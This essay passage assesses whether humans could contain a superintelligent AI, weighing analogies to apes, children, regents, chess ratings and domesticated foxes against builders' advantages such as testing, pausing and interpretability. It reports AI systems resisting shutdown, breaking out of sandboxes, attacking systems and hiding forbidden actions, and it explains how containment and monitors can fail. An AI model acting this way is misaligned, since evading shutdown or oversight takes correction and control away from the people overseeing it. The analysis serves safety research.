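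Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, make essentially this criticism. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The great majority of models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. An agent in these models is perfectly intelligent only in that it chooses perfectly from a list of actions that both parties have seen. People worry that a superintelligent AI would think of actions that aren't on the list.

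A few economists have modelled principals who are unaware of some of the agent's options. In one paper, an employee can improve short-term results in ways that harm the employer later, and the employer is worse off for not knowing this. Carlier and Davidson thought such results followed too directly from the assumptions to teach much about AI. They also found that small changes to a model can completely change its results, so a finding about shareholders and managers may not apply elsewhere.

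Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce any contract. In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues that Hanson's case depends entirely on such outside protection. He points out that human agents betray their principals "when they can get away with it". Carlier and Davidson reply that people would stop using AI if they found they couldn't enforce agreements with it. But one of Cotra's Schemers would keep every agreement until enforcement no longer mattered, so people might not find out in time. Even the branch of the theory about restricting what an agent may do, which is close to containment, assumes that the restrictions will hold.

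Agency rent can also be too narrow a measure of what goes wrong. If a manager spends his honest wages on a gun and shoots the owner, the rent is zero. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't require unusually high rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, save them, and end up with more influence than people.

Replying to Carlier and Davidson online, Hanson said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from other agents. He thinks the complaint about doubtful assumptions proves too much, since critics can make it about any economic theory. Employers are unaware of many things their employees might do, and if that caused a large share of real delegation problems, he would expect economists to have good reason to model it.

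He has a point about ordinary business. Owners delegate to better-informed people all the time, and most companies survive the fraud that is common enough among them. This is good evidence that an employer can keep control without being able to judge all the work, so it counts against the second premise in its general form. It is much weaker evidence against the third, because managers know far more than shareholders but are hardly more intelligent, and shareholders can hire auditors as clever as any manager.

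### How children differ from people facing AI

Children lack knowledge as well as ability, and the two are hard to separate. An eight-year-old has never read a balance sheet or met a fraudster, whereas the people who deal with a superintelligent AI will include accountants, engineers and detectives. If the child in Cotra's story fails because she is ignorant, this difference is critical and favours optimists about containment. If she fails because she couldn't follow the adult's reasoning even when it was carefully explained, extra knowledge won't save people in her position. Both probably play a part. Ignorance probably isn't the whole explanation, because an adult heir who knows nothing about business can hire an auditor and understand the report, which an eight-year-old mostly can't.

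Evolved care and the law make real children safer than their own abilities would. Most adults feel protective even towards children they have never met, and courts punish guardians who steal. An AI would not feel protective unless people somehow trained it to, and the threat of prison would not deter it. This difference favours pessimists. It doesn't affect Cotra's argument, since she already assumes that the child has no reliable protector. But it seriously weakens the reassuring comparison with a mother and baby, because the baby does well only because its mother cares for it. Hinton's proposal is about how to build AI, and it depends on giving AI the protective care that it would otherwise lack.

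Other adults can watch a guardian because they are as capable as he is. Such adults protected Henry III, and they protect shareholders today. Humans would be less capable than a superintelligent AI, so only other AI systems could watch it as equals. If people couldn't trust any of those systems, this would be another critical difference from the loyal regents and honest managers that optimists cite. If they could trust some of them, Cotra's child would instead be the poor comparison, because she has no adult on her side.

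Child kings also grow up, so a regent who behaves badly may have to answer to an adult king in ten years' time. The king's disadvantage shrinks every year even if he does nothing. People would not catch up with a superintelligent AI just by waiting, and they might fall further behind, so successful regencies are a poor guide to permanent control of an AI. A date on which power must end can also be dangerous. Edward V's coronation was due in June 1483 and would probably have ended Richard's position as protector, so Richard had to act before then or risk losing his chance. An AI whose lead was growing would have no such deadline unless people planned to replace it. It could behave well for years without losing its chance to take power, so people could infer less about its intentions from those years than they could from the same years of good behaviour by a regent.

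## Whether apes, humans and AI lie on one scale of intelligence

Comparing the size of the gap between a superintelligent AI and humans with that between humans and gorillas, or between an adult and a five-year-old, makes sense only if there is some way to measure both gaps. Most people who make the comparison seem to picture a single scale, with animals towards one end, humans further along and AI beyond them. If there is no such scale, an AI could be better than humans at everything without being above them in the way that humans are above gorillas.

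### Yudkowsky's line

In *My Childhood Role Model*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) drew the best-known version of this scale. He observed that people deal socially only with other people, so to them the scale of intelligence seems to run from "village idiot" to Einstein. His own, longer scale has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the last two close together, and continues a long way to the right.

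Yudkowsky argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that their genes differ only slightly. Both differ much more in design from a chimpanzee. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

The list of brain parts is weak evidence, since a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A more serious problem is that the line measures differences in design, while the ape argument is about differences in ability. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why the size of one difference need not match the size of the other. She was responding to people who inferred from the similarity of human brains that AI would pass through the range of human ability almost at once.

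Grace imagines a yard of rocket cars that look much the same. Some go at hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix a slow one in an afternoon. A home-made vehicle that has just reached two miles an hour may be as fast as a broken rocket car, but its builder still has perhaps two centuries of design work to do to match the working ones. Human brains may vary in a similar way. Harmful mutations keep arising while natural selection removes them, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to design a better brain.

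This means that how much two minds differ in design doesn't determine how much they differ in performance. Hofstadter could be right about Einstein even though Einstein's brain was much like anyone else's, and the enormous difference in design between a brain and a computer doesn't guarantee an enormous difference in performance. But Grace's argument doesn't imply that humans are near the top of any scale, and she told a commenter that she thought AI far beyond human abilities was likely.

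Yudkowsky has better evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level. A person needs full concentration, and trillions of synapses, to multiply two three-digit numbers without pencil and paper. He thinks evolution fitted the brain for tasks such as hunting and arguing over food, so it would be surprising if it were close to the best possible instrument for physics. One can also argue that the first species able to build a civilisation would have started as soon as it barely could, so humans would be among the least capable minds that could build one. Both arguments seem sound to me, but neither shows how far intelligence can exceed ours.

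Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the difference between them is small, because the chimpanzee may be unable to recognize it. Someone who has never played chess can't tell a strong club player from the world champion by watching them, although the champion would win nearly every game.

### Distances in chess

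Chess has something that general intelligence lacks, a scale with a precise meaning. Under the Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player whose opponent is rated d points higher has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

For a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so E is about 1/57, or 1.7 per cent. The weaker player would get fewer than two points from 100 games, perhaps by drawing three and losing the rest.

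Magnus Vinding uses these ratings in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* to argue that lines like Yudkowsky's are badly out of proportion. A beginner is rated about 300, and the highest human rating so far is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect chess machine would be rated about 3,600. The human range therefore covers nearly 2,600 points, with only about 700 above it. Computers also took more than four decades, and a millionfold increase in computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. Vinding accepts that chess is a limited game and can't settle the matter by itself.

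His ceiling looks out of date at first sight. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between chess programs, rates Stockfish 19 at 3,905. Carlsen still led the human list in March 2026 with 2,840, according to Chess.com's *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Simply subtracting these ratings gives a gap of 1,065 points and an expected score for Carlsen of about 0.2 per cent.

But ratings are comparable only among players in the same pool, and top programs now play almost entirely against one another. Pohl warns that these programs have no realistic human ratings and calls his own unit "Celo", for computer Elo. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 points in one variant of chess and 3,829 in another. The new figures therefore don't refute the estimate of 3,600, but they do show that programs are still improving. In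 Pohl's matches, Stockfish 16, from 2023, scored only 37 per cent against Stockfish 19.

Even if Vinding has the proportions right, they give little reassurance that humans could control a superintelligent AI. With a gap of 700 points, the best human loses almost every game. With the gap of nearly 2,600 points between a beginner and Carlsen, the formula gives the beginner about one point in three million games. The second gap is more than three times as wide, but a ten-game match would probably end much the same way with either. An AI might need only a modest lead in the relevant skills to win a contest reliably, even if that lead is smaller than the one humans have over apes.

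How much an advantage in intelligence helps also depends on the contest. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can draw every game against any opponent, because there are so few possible moves. Chess has far more, and attacking a computer network or running a company has more still. People trying to contain an AI would therefore want to limit its options, for instance by letting it answer only yes or no to questions they had written beforehand. Its greater intelligence would then help it much less, but it would also be much less useful.

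### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the single scale altogether. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and badly with others. Reducing this to one number requires sorting tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts, and a different but equally reasonable choice of weights could give a very different number. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes sophisticated processing, but there is no obvious way to decide how much it should count relative to solving verbal puzzles.

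Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses *familiar intelligence*, and expect AI to have *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman abilities with errors few people would make. Their main example is image classifiers. Researchers can make a normally reliable program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues supported with experiments in 2019. Critics have instead taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing, but humans have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence.

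Some minds can be ranked by intelligence even without a single scale. A system that met the definition in the Future of Life Institute's letter would outperform people on essentially every cognitive task, so it would count as more intelligent than people however those tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument gives no reason to deny this, though they think such a system is much less likely than one that is far ahead in many areas and behind in some.

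There is good reason to doubt claims about *how much* more intelligent one agent is than another, because the answer depends on the measure. Suppose a gorilla can solve 1 of 100 problems, a person 50 and an AI 99. The person solves 49 more than the gorilla, and the AI solves 49 more than the person, so the two steps look equal. By the ratio of problems solved, the step to AI looks much smaller, because the person solves 50 times as many as the gorilla and the AI only about twice as many as the person. By the ratio of failures, it looks much larger, because the person fails about half as often as the gorilla and the AI a fiftieth as often as the person. "As far above us as we are above gorillas" therefore has no definite meaning without a chosen measure, and anyone who uses it to support a forecast also has to explain why that measure predicts control.

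Existing systems fit the description of strange intelligence fairly well. When Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026, language models could already score above the human average on IQ tests, but AI systems still struggled with everyday visual scenes and with tasks that needed skilful hands. A high IQ score may go with a wider set of abilities in people, but it does not guarantee them in a machine. Similarly, OpenAI's models refuted a central conjecture of computer science in October 2026, but this mathematical result gave little indication of how well they would do at other tasks, such as running a shop.

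An AI with uneven abilities could escape containment long before it was superintelligent. If it could find software flaws better than any security expert, it wouldn't need to understand jokes or count reliably to escape. Its silly mistakes might even make the people containing it careless. People could try to exploit its weaknesses, but they would have to find them first, and developers have commercial reasons to fix any they find.

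The comparison with children is particularly misleading here. Adults are better than five-year-olds at almost everything, and they remember being five, so they have a good idea of what a child will miss. People have no such guide to an AI's weaknesses, and it may notice things in its surroundings that they can't perceive.

### Understanding a mind in general terms

Robin Hanson, quoted in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, believes people can understand much about a wide variety of possible minds, including ones more capable than our own, because they can think abstractly and have sciences that deal with minds, from neuroscience to computer science. He is replying to the claim, sometimes made, that future machines will be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Goldfish, he argues, fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought.

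The writer Ramez Naam gives the extreme example of a computer that surrounds a star and uses all the star's energy. He can calculate how much computing it could do, and he knows that the speed of light would delay messages between it and another such computer. He also expects its parts to compete for resources, and would use game theory to predict some of the results. No chimpanzee understands human politics nearly this well.

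Some people go further and say that the human mind is *universal*, a view the physicist David Deutsch has defended at length. The idea comes from computing. Some simple machines can't solve certain problems however long they run, but any general-purpose computer can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory. If human minds are general-purpose in this sense and ape minds are not, a superintelligence could not surpass humans in the way humans surpassed apes. It could only do what humans can do, faster and with less effort. Chimpanzees would never build a rocket, but it is hard to name anything useful that an AI could do and human civilisation never could.

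Many adults seem unable to learn quantum physics, which casts doubt on the claim that humans can understand anything given enough time and memory. Defenders of the claim reply that most of these adults could learn it with enough time and help, and that the exceptions don't disprove the claim, just as a broken laptop doesn't prove that computers aren't universal. Nobody has shown which side is right. But even if the defenders are right, most of the case for pessimism about containment remains, because people may not have enough time or memory to understand what a superintelligent AI is doing.

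Time matters most obviously. If an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as its keepers, a plan it works out in one hour could take them a thousand hours, or about six weeks, to reconstruct, and by then it may have carried the plan out. Memory matters because some good decisions have no short explanation. A Go program may choose one move over another after evaluating a huge number of continuations, and the only short explanation it can give may be that it rated that move higher. Scale matters because a single AI might follow events in thousands of places and act when a few details lined up, whereas people would have to divide the watching among many observers, none of whom would see the whole pattern.

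Understanding in general how an opponent works can be of little help in beating it. Anyone can learn that the chess engine Stockfish searches through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Knowing this is enough to predict that Stockfish will win, but not to predict its next move, and it doesn't help much in responding to that move. Hanson's claim is about understanding a mind in this general way, so it can be entirely correct even if people lose to that mind every time.

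General knowledge is more useful for choosing limits that don't depend on predicting what the AI will do next. Naam's calculations apply to any computer, however clever its program. A chip with no power supply does nothing, and a signal can't travel faster than light. People can build barriers that rely on such facts, which gorillas could never do. But these barriers can't be complete if the AI is to be useful.

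### The October 2026 proofs

In October 2026, AI systems produced a result about *3-SAT*, a standard problem in computer science, that experts had not seen before and that humans then had to make sense of. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each of which contains three variables or their opposites and requires at least one of the three to be true. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to the variables meets every condition. A computer can check a single assignment almost instantly, but 100 variables have 2^100 possible assignments, which is more than a million trillion trillion.

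In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and researchers then worked with Claude to make the paper clearer. The paper's web page labels the level of human understanding as "some parts".

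Human experts soon understood the result well enough to write their own proofs. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that gave up some of the algorithm's speed for simplicity. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

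In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the original paper's definitions to work out when the algorithm starts to do anything cleverer than trying every possibility, a threshold missing from that paper. Even the better of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm refutes the hypothesis but has no practical use.

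No ape has ever simplified a piece of human work or found an unstated limit in it. This contrast is strong evidence against the idea that people must relate to a more able mind's work as apes relate to ours. But the systems involved weren't superintelligent, so the episode doesn't show that people could do the same with a superintelligence's work. Mazor and Pass also used ChatGPT extensively to explore approaches and turn sketches into proofs, though they credit the main ideas to themselves. If people need such help, their understanding depends on an AI they can trust.

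Keeping up with the results was also harder than understanding any one of them. When the refutation appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that experts were still struggling to digest the earlier results. People may be able to understand each thing an AI produces and still fall further behind.

Proofs are also unusually easy to check. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a simple program can test every step. A person who trusts that program can skip the argument and read only the statement of the theorem, to check that it means what it should. Szeider did this and found the statement correct, though for a slightly slower algorithm than the one the paper describes. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the Computational Complexity post, thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false, although he had not verified the proof.

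It is much harder to state precisely what containment requires. "This drug design contains nothing that would help the AI escape" isn't a theorem, and any formal substitute might leave out what matters. The AI that refuted the hypothesis also had no apparent reason to hide anything, unlike Cotra's Schemers.

Anyone can quickly test a proposed solution to a 3-SAT problem, but there may be no quick way to confirm that no solution exists. Similarly, an AI trying to escape needs to find only one way out, while its keepers want to confirm that there is none. A long, machine-checkable proof could sometimes confirm this, but only for the parts of the system that the keepers had described correctly.

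### The gap that matters for containment

Containment therefore depends on more specific differences than how far apart humans and AI are on Yudkowsky's line. The most important is probably how quickly the AI can find flaws in its containment compared with how quickly people, with whatever help they can trust, can find and fix them.

A simple model shows why keepers may fail to contain an AI even if they are better than it at finding flaws in its containment. Suppose the AI and its keepers search for each flaw at the same time, each with a constant chance of finding it per hour. If the keepers are ten times as likely as the AI to find a given flaw in any hour, they will find it first with probability 10/11, or 91 per cent. But if there are 20 flaws and the searches are independent, the keepers' chance of finding all 20 first is (10/11)^20, or about 15 per cent. If the AI is instead the one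 with the tenfold advantage, the keepers have a 9 per cent chance of finding a single flaw first and almost no chance of finding all 20 first.

| Who finds each flaw faster | Chance that keepers win with 1 flaw | Chance that keepers win with 20 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Keepers, by a factor of 10 | 91% | 15% |
| Keepers, by a factor of 100 | 99% | 82% |
| AI, by a factor of 10 | 9% | Practically zero |

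The model leaves out persuasion and assumes that an AI uses every flaw as soon as it finds it. It also gives the keepers no head start, although they could search for months before switching the AI on. But people can estimate its quantities, such as the number of flaws and the speed of each side. With the same access and time, a superintelligent AI would by definition find flaws faster than the keepers. How much faster is unknown, and neither gorillas nor five-year-olds provide an estimate, because neither has ever tried to find a barrier's flaws before a more able party did.

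## What it changes that people build the AI

People build AI, whereas gorillas didn't design humans and children don't design adults. People can therefore influence an AI's aims, test it before it has any power, copy it, pause it and look inside it. They also supply its chips and electricity, and they have been warned about the risks. Each of these advantages undermines the comparison only if it stops greater ability from leading to control. Some do so only under conditions that a superintelligent AI might not meet, though optimists often treat them all as one decisive difference.

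### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people fear AI because they confuse intelligence with ambition. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They say people link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. But Asian elephants are also clever, and the females live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans, which are clever too, don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and that AI doesn't need a survival instinct because it didn't evolve.

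The psychologist Steven Pinker also argues, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, that reasoning need not come with goals such as beating rivals. Jet planes fly better than eagles, he notes, but nobody expects them to swoop down and carry off cattle. In humans, reasoning and such goals occur together because natural selection is competitive. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

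To displace people, an AI would only need aims that use up something people need. The people who cleared gorilla forests mostly had no wish to dominate gorillas. They wanted farmland and timber, and the gorillas were in the way. So although Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate, this is a weak answer to the ape argument.

Many aims also give an agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its temperament. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it succeeds 99 per cent of the time if nobody interferes, but has a 5 per cent chance of being switched off on the way. Its chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent. If it can disable the switch without otherwise reducing its chance of success, that chance rises to 99 per cent, so the best plan includes disabling the switch.

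LeCun answers that builders would put safeguards into the objective. If they deduct 0.1 from the robot's score for disabling the switch, it scores 0.89 if it disables the switch and 0.94 if it doesn't. This works if the penalty covers everything that has the same effect as disabling the switch, and if the robot has the objective its builders wrote down. The second condition is a problem for language models, because nobody writes their aims into them directly. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well, and then have to infer its aims from its behaviour.

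An agent that has a reason to resist won't necessarily do so. A robot that might lose a fight with its owners has a good reason not to start one, and some clever animals don't seek power, which shows that a mind can be intelligent without seeking it. But the more an AI's abilities exceed people's, the less likely it is to lose, so a superintelligent AI would have less reason to avoid a conflict than current systems do.

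The evidence from current systems is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude and other systems had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Yann LeCun blames the recent incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the isolated environments that are supposed to hold AI agents, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

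We can learn from a leak how an agent got out, but not why. It may have left only because something outside was useful for its task. In that case, LeCun would be right that the agent had no wish to dominate, and Russell that it didn't need one to get out.

LeCun doesn't deny that machines will eventually match people in every domain. In LeCun and Manyika (2026, in *Learning Abstractions*), he expects AI to work like a staff of research assistants who may be smarter than the scientists directing them, and says "we will still be their boss". He compares this to a professor's relationship with a doctoral student, except that the student is supposed to become independent one day. The comparison holds only if the AI accepts its place as an assistant, and its builders have to bring that about. LeCun also says that managers who want breakthroughs must give human researchers "a very long leash".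 People who wanted breakthroughs from AI would be tempted to do the same.

If builders can reliably give an AI aims that don't conflict with people's, then people differ from gorillas in a crucial way, because gorillas lost their forests when human aims conflicted with theirs. This would make containment less necessary, but it wouldn't show that containment works.

### The Siberian foxes

Domestication is a more hopeful comparison than the gorillas, because people changed what animals were inclined to do. The best-documented case began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the project after his death, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). An experimenter offered each cub food by hand while trying to stroke it, once a month until it was about seven months old. The researchers bred only the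 tamest foxes, usually no more than 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females. The foxes otherwise had little contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding rather than training.

The tamest class of foxes sought people out, whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. They made up 18 per cent of cubs in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the time Trut wrote. The breeders achieved this without knowing which genes they were changing or how a fox's brain works. That is encouraging for AI developers, who don't fully understand their models either.

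The institute also successfully bred a second line of foxes for aggression towards people. The method produces whatever trait the breeders select for, so a good result depends on selecting the right trait. AI companies select for helpfulness and good conduct, but also for persistence at difficult tasks, and these goals can conflict.

The foxes were much less capable than their breeders, which is the most important difference from superintelligent AI. No fox knew that its response to the hand would determine whether it had cubs, so its response was a reliable sign of its temperament. A superintelligent AI would understand what its trainers were looking for, so its good behaviour would be weaker evidence of good aims. The foxes also lived in cages throughout the experiment, so nobody depended on their tameness to contain them.

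### Evolution as the builder

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare building AI to natural selection producing humans, a case in which the builder loses. Selection favoured genes that led to more descendants, but the people it produced don't care above all about having descendants. They enjoy sweet food and sex, which used to go along with survival and reproduction, and once they were clever enough, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training similarly selects an AI for good behaviour, but the AI may end up with aims that only happened to go along with good behaviour during training.

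The fact that people build AI counts against the comparison with gorillas but not the comparison with evolution, because the latter includes a builder. Critics have found other faults with the comparison with evolution.

One difference is that natural selection has no intentions. The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, objected that AI developers are trying to produce minds that keep their aims in unfamiliar surroundings, which selection never was. Developers can put a model in strange situations, see what it does and retrain it, whereas nobody tested how early humans would respond to contraceptives.

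Quintin Pope objects on more technical grounds that selection acts on genes, while people learn most of their particular desires during their own lives. People who love ice cream today grew up in a world that already had it. Comparing ancient and modern humans is therefore, in Pope's view, like comparing two AI models with different training data, not like watching one model change its behaviour after release. He thinks AI training has more in common with learning within a lifetime than with evolution, because training directly adjusts the connections that produce behaviour.

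This objection weakens the comparison considerably, though learning within a lifetime isn't entirely reassuring either. Parents and teachers reward children for years. Most children turn out roughly as their society hopes, but some learn mainly to please whoever is watching.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Cannell denies that selection failed. He argues that humans, who number more than eight billion, have been enormously successful at spreading their genes. That is true so far, but birth rates in many countries are now below the level that keeps a population steady, and people chose to have fewer children without caring what it does to their genes.

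Even if these criticisms are right, we know that a process that selects for behaviour can produce a capable mind whose aims differ from what it was selected for, because evolution has done this at least once, in humans. But a single case is weak evidence of how often it will happen with AI, especially since the people building AI, unlike evolution, can look ahead.

### Testing before release

Pinker thinks that stories of AI catastrophe are self-refuting, because they require people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Engineers do test AI models extensively, whereas gorillas never tested humans. This difference would be critical if testing could show how an AI will behave once it has the chance to take control.

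Joe Carlsmith explains why this is difficult. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones, which are situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. His plan has four steps:

1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour there.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another, until there is good reason to expect that it will follow instructions on dangerous inputs too.
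4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

The third step is the hardest to replace with ordinary testing. An engineer can load a model bridge until it collapses, then build a better one, but people can't let a superintelligent AI take over to learn when that happens. They have to predict its behaviour on dangerous inputs from its behaviour on safe ones.

Unlike a bridge, an AI may also know that it is being tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, researchers found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The model might have behaved just as well outside the test, as many people do when no one is watching, but its belief makes good test results harder to interpret. A more able model would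 presumably recognise tests more often.

### Copies and pauses

Because people can copy an AI model, they can repeat a test on it as many times as they like. If the model has the same small chance, p, of failing in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if testers see no failures in 10,000 trials, they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. But if copies of the model then carry out a million tasks a day, there could still be almost 300 failures a day. The estimate also holds only if the trials resemble the real tasks, so it is much more reliable for random faults than for deliberate ones.

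All copies of a model share its faults, which can help the people watching them. If they catch one copy planning an escape, they have reason to suspect every copy, whereas guards who catch one prisoner doing so learn little about the others.

Pausing an AI removes its advantage in speed, because people can then take as long as they need to work out what it has done. Gorillas could never pause humans. But pausing works only if the AI doesn't interfere. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, sabotaged a shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it.

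Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were confusing, because the model also had a task to finish. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions clearly stated that the shutdown took priority. Palisade later found that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but didn't remove it from every model. Confusion therefore seems to explain much of it, but a model with an unfinished task sometimes stayed on when the instructions were unclear, which is still unwelcome.

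### Looking inside

Gorillas couldn't see what humans were planning. If people could reliably read an AI's plans, the AI would lose the advantage of surprise, and people's situation would differ critically from the gorillas'. But a model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into text. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of a list of numbers, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Training doesn't reward the descriptions for being readable or accurate, but they still became more informative as it continued.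 AI agents that used the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents using other methods. The researchers also checked their findings about Claude with independent techniques.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its priorities away from explaining neural networks completely. It had spent years trying to do this by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

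The change is happening partly because an easier method, reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer, is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

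Inspection gives people an advantage that gorillas never had, but people can't yet rely on it. It may be hard to extend to a superintelligent AI, since the translator in Anthropic's tool starts as a copy of the model people are unsure about. But people wouldn't need to follow every thought, because detecting that an AI intends to escape its limits is a much smaller task than understanding how it plans to do so.

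### Chips, electricity and warnings

Pinker argues that without human cooperation even a very intelligent AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a faster chip for itself and then has to get it made. Making it takes a factory with airlocks and specialised equipment, a lot of energy, and materials from all over the world.

An AI's greater ability wouldn't give it control over people as long as they could cut off its supply of chips and were willing to. Their willingness looks like the weaker condition. Companies build chip factories and data centres because they expect to profit from them, so an AI wouldn't have to trick or force anyone into helping it. An AI that needed people to make its chips would have a reason to keep on good terms with them, but only until machines could do the work.

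The last difference is that people have been warned and could act on the warning, which gorillas couldn't have done. In 2018, Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamper-proof computer was "Don't build one". At the time, he knew of no project to build a generally intelligent machine, and he noted that no program had tried to take over its laboratory. Several companies now say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, and models have broken out of test environments.

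The people who build AI don't necessarily act on warnings. If LeCun is right that the recent incidents came from leaky sandboxes, then the companies involved built leaky sandboxes even after years of public discussion about AI escaping. Warnings make a critical difference to the comparison only if enough people believe them and act in time.

### Which advantages could survive a wide gap

Some of the builders' advantages require people to outthink the AI, or at least keep up with it. Others rest on physical facts, or on decisions people made while the AI was still weak.

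| Advantage | What it depends on | With a very large ability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing aims | The right aims taking hold while people can still correct mistakes | Could last, but so could a mistake |
| Testing | The AI behaving in tests as it would outside them | Probably weakens |
| Copying | Trials that resemble real tasks | Still reveals random faults, but not deliberate ones |
| Pausing | People controlling the switch and using it | Could last if pauses follow a fixed schedule |
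| Inspection | Translations that people can trust | Unknown |
| Supplying chips and power | The AI having no other source | Could last until it has one |
| Having a warning | People acting on it | Useful mainly before the gap opens |

People's influence over an AI's aims is the only one of these that might grow stronger as the gap in ability widens. An AI that cares about people has a reason to keep caring as it becomes more able, and its greater ability would help it do so. But an AI with the wrong aims would also have a reason to keep them, and greater ability to keep them, so people have to get the aims right early.

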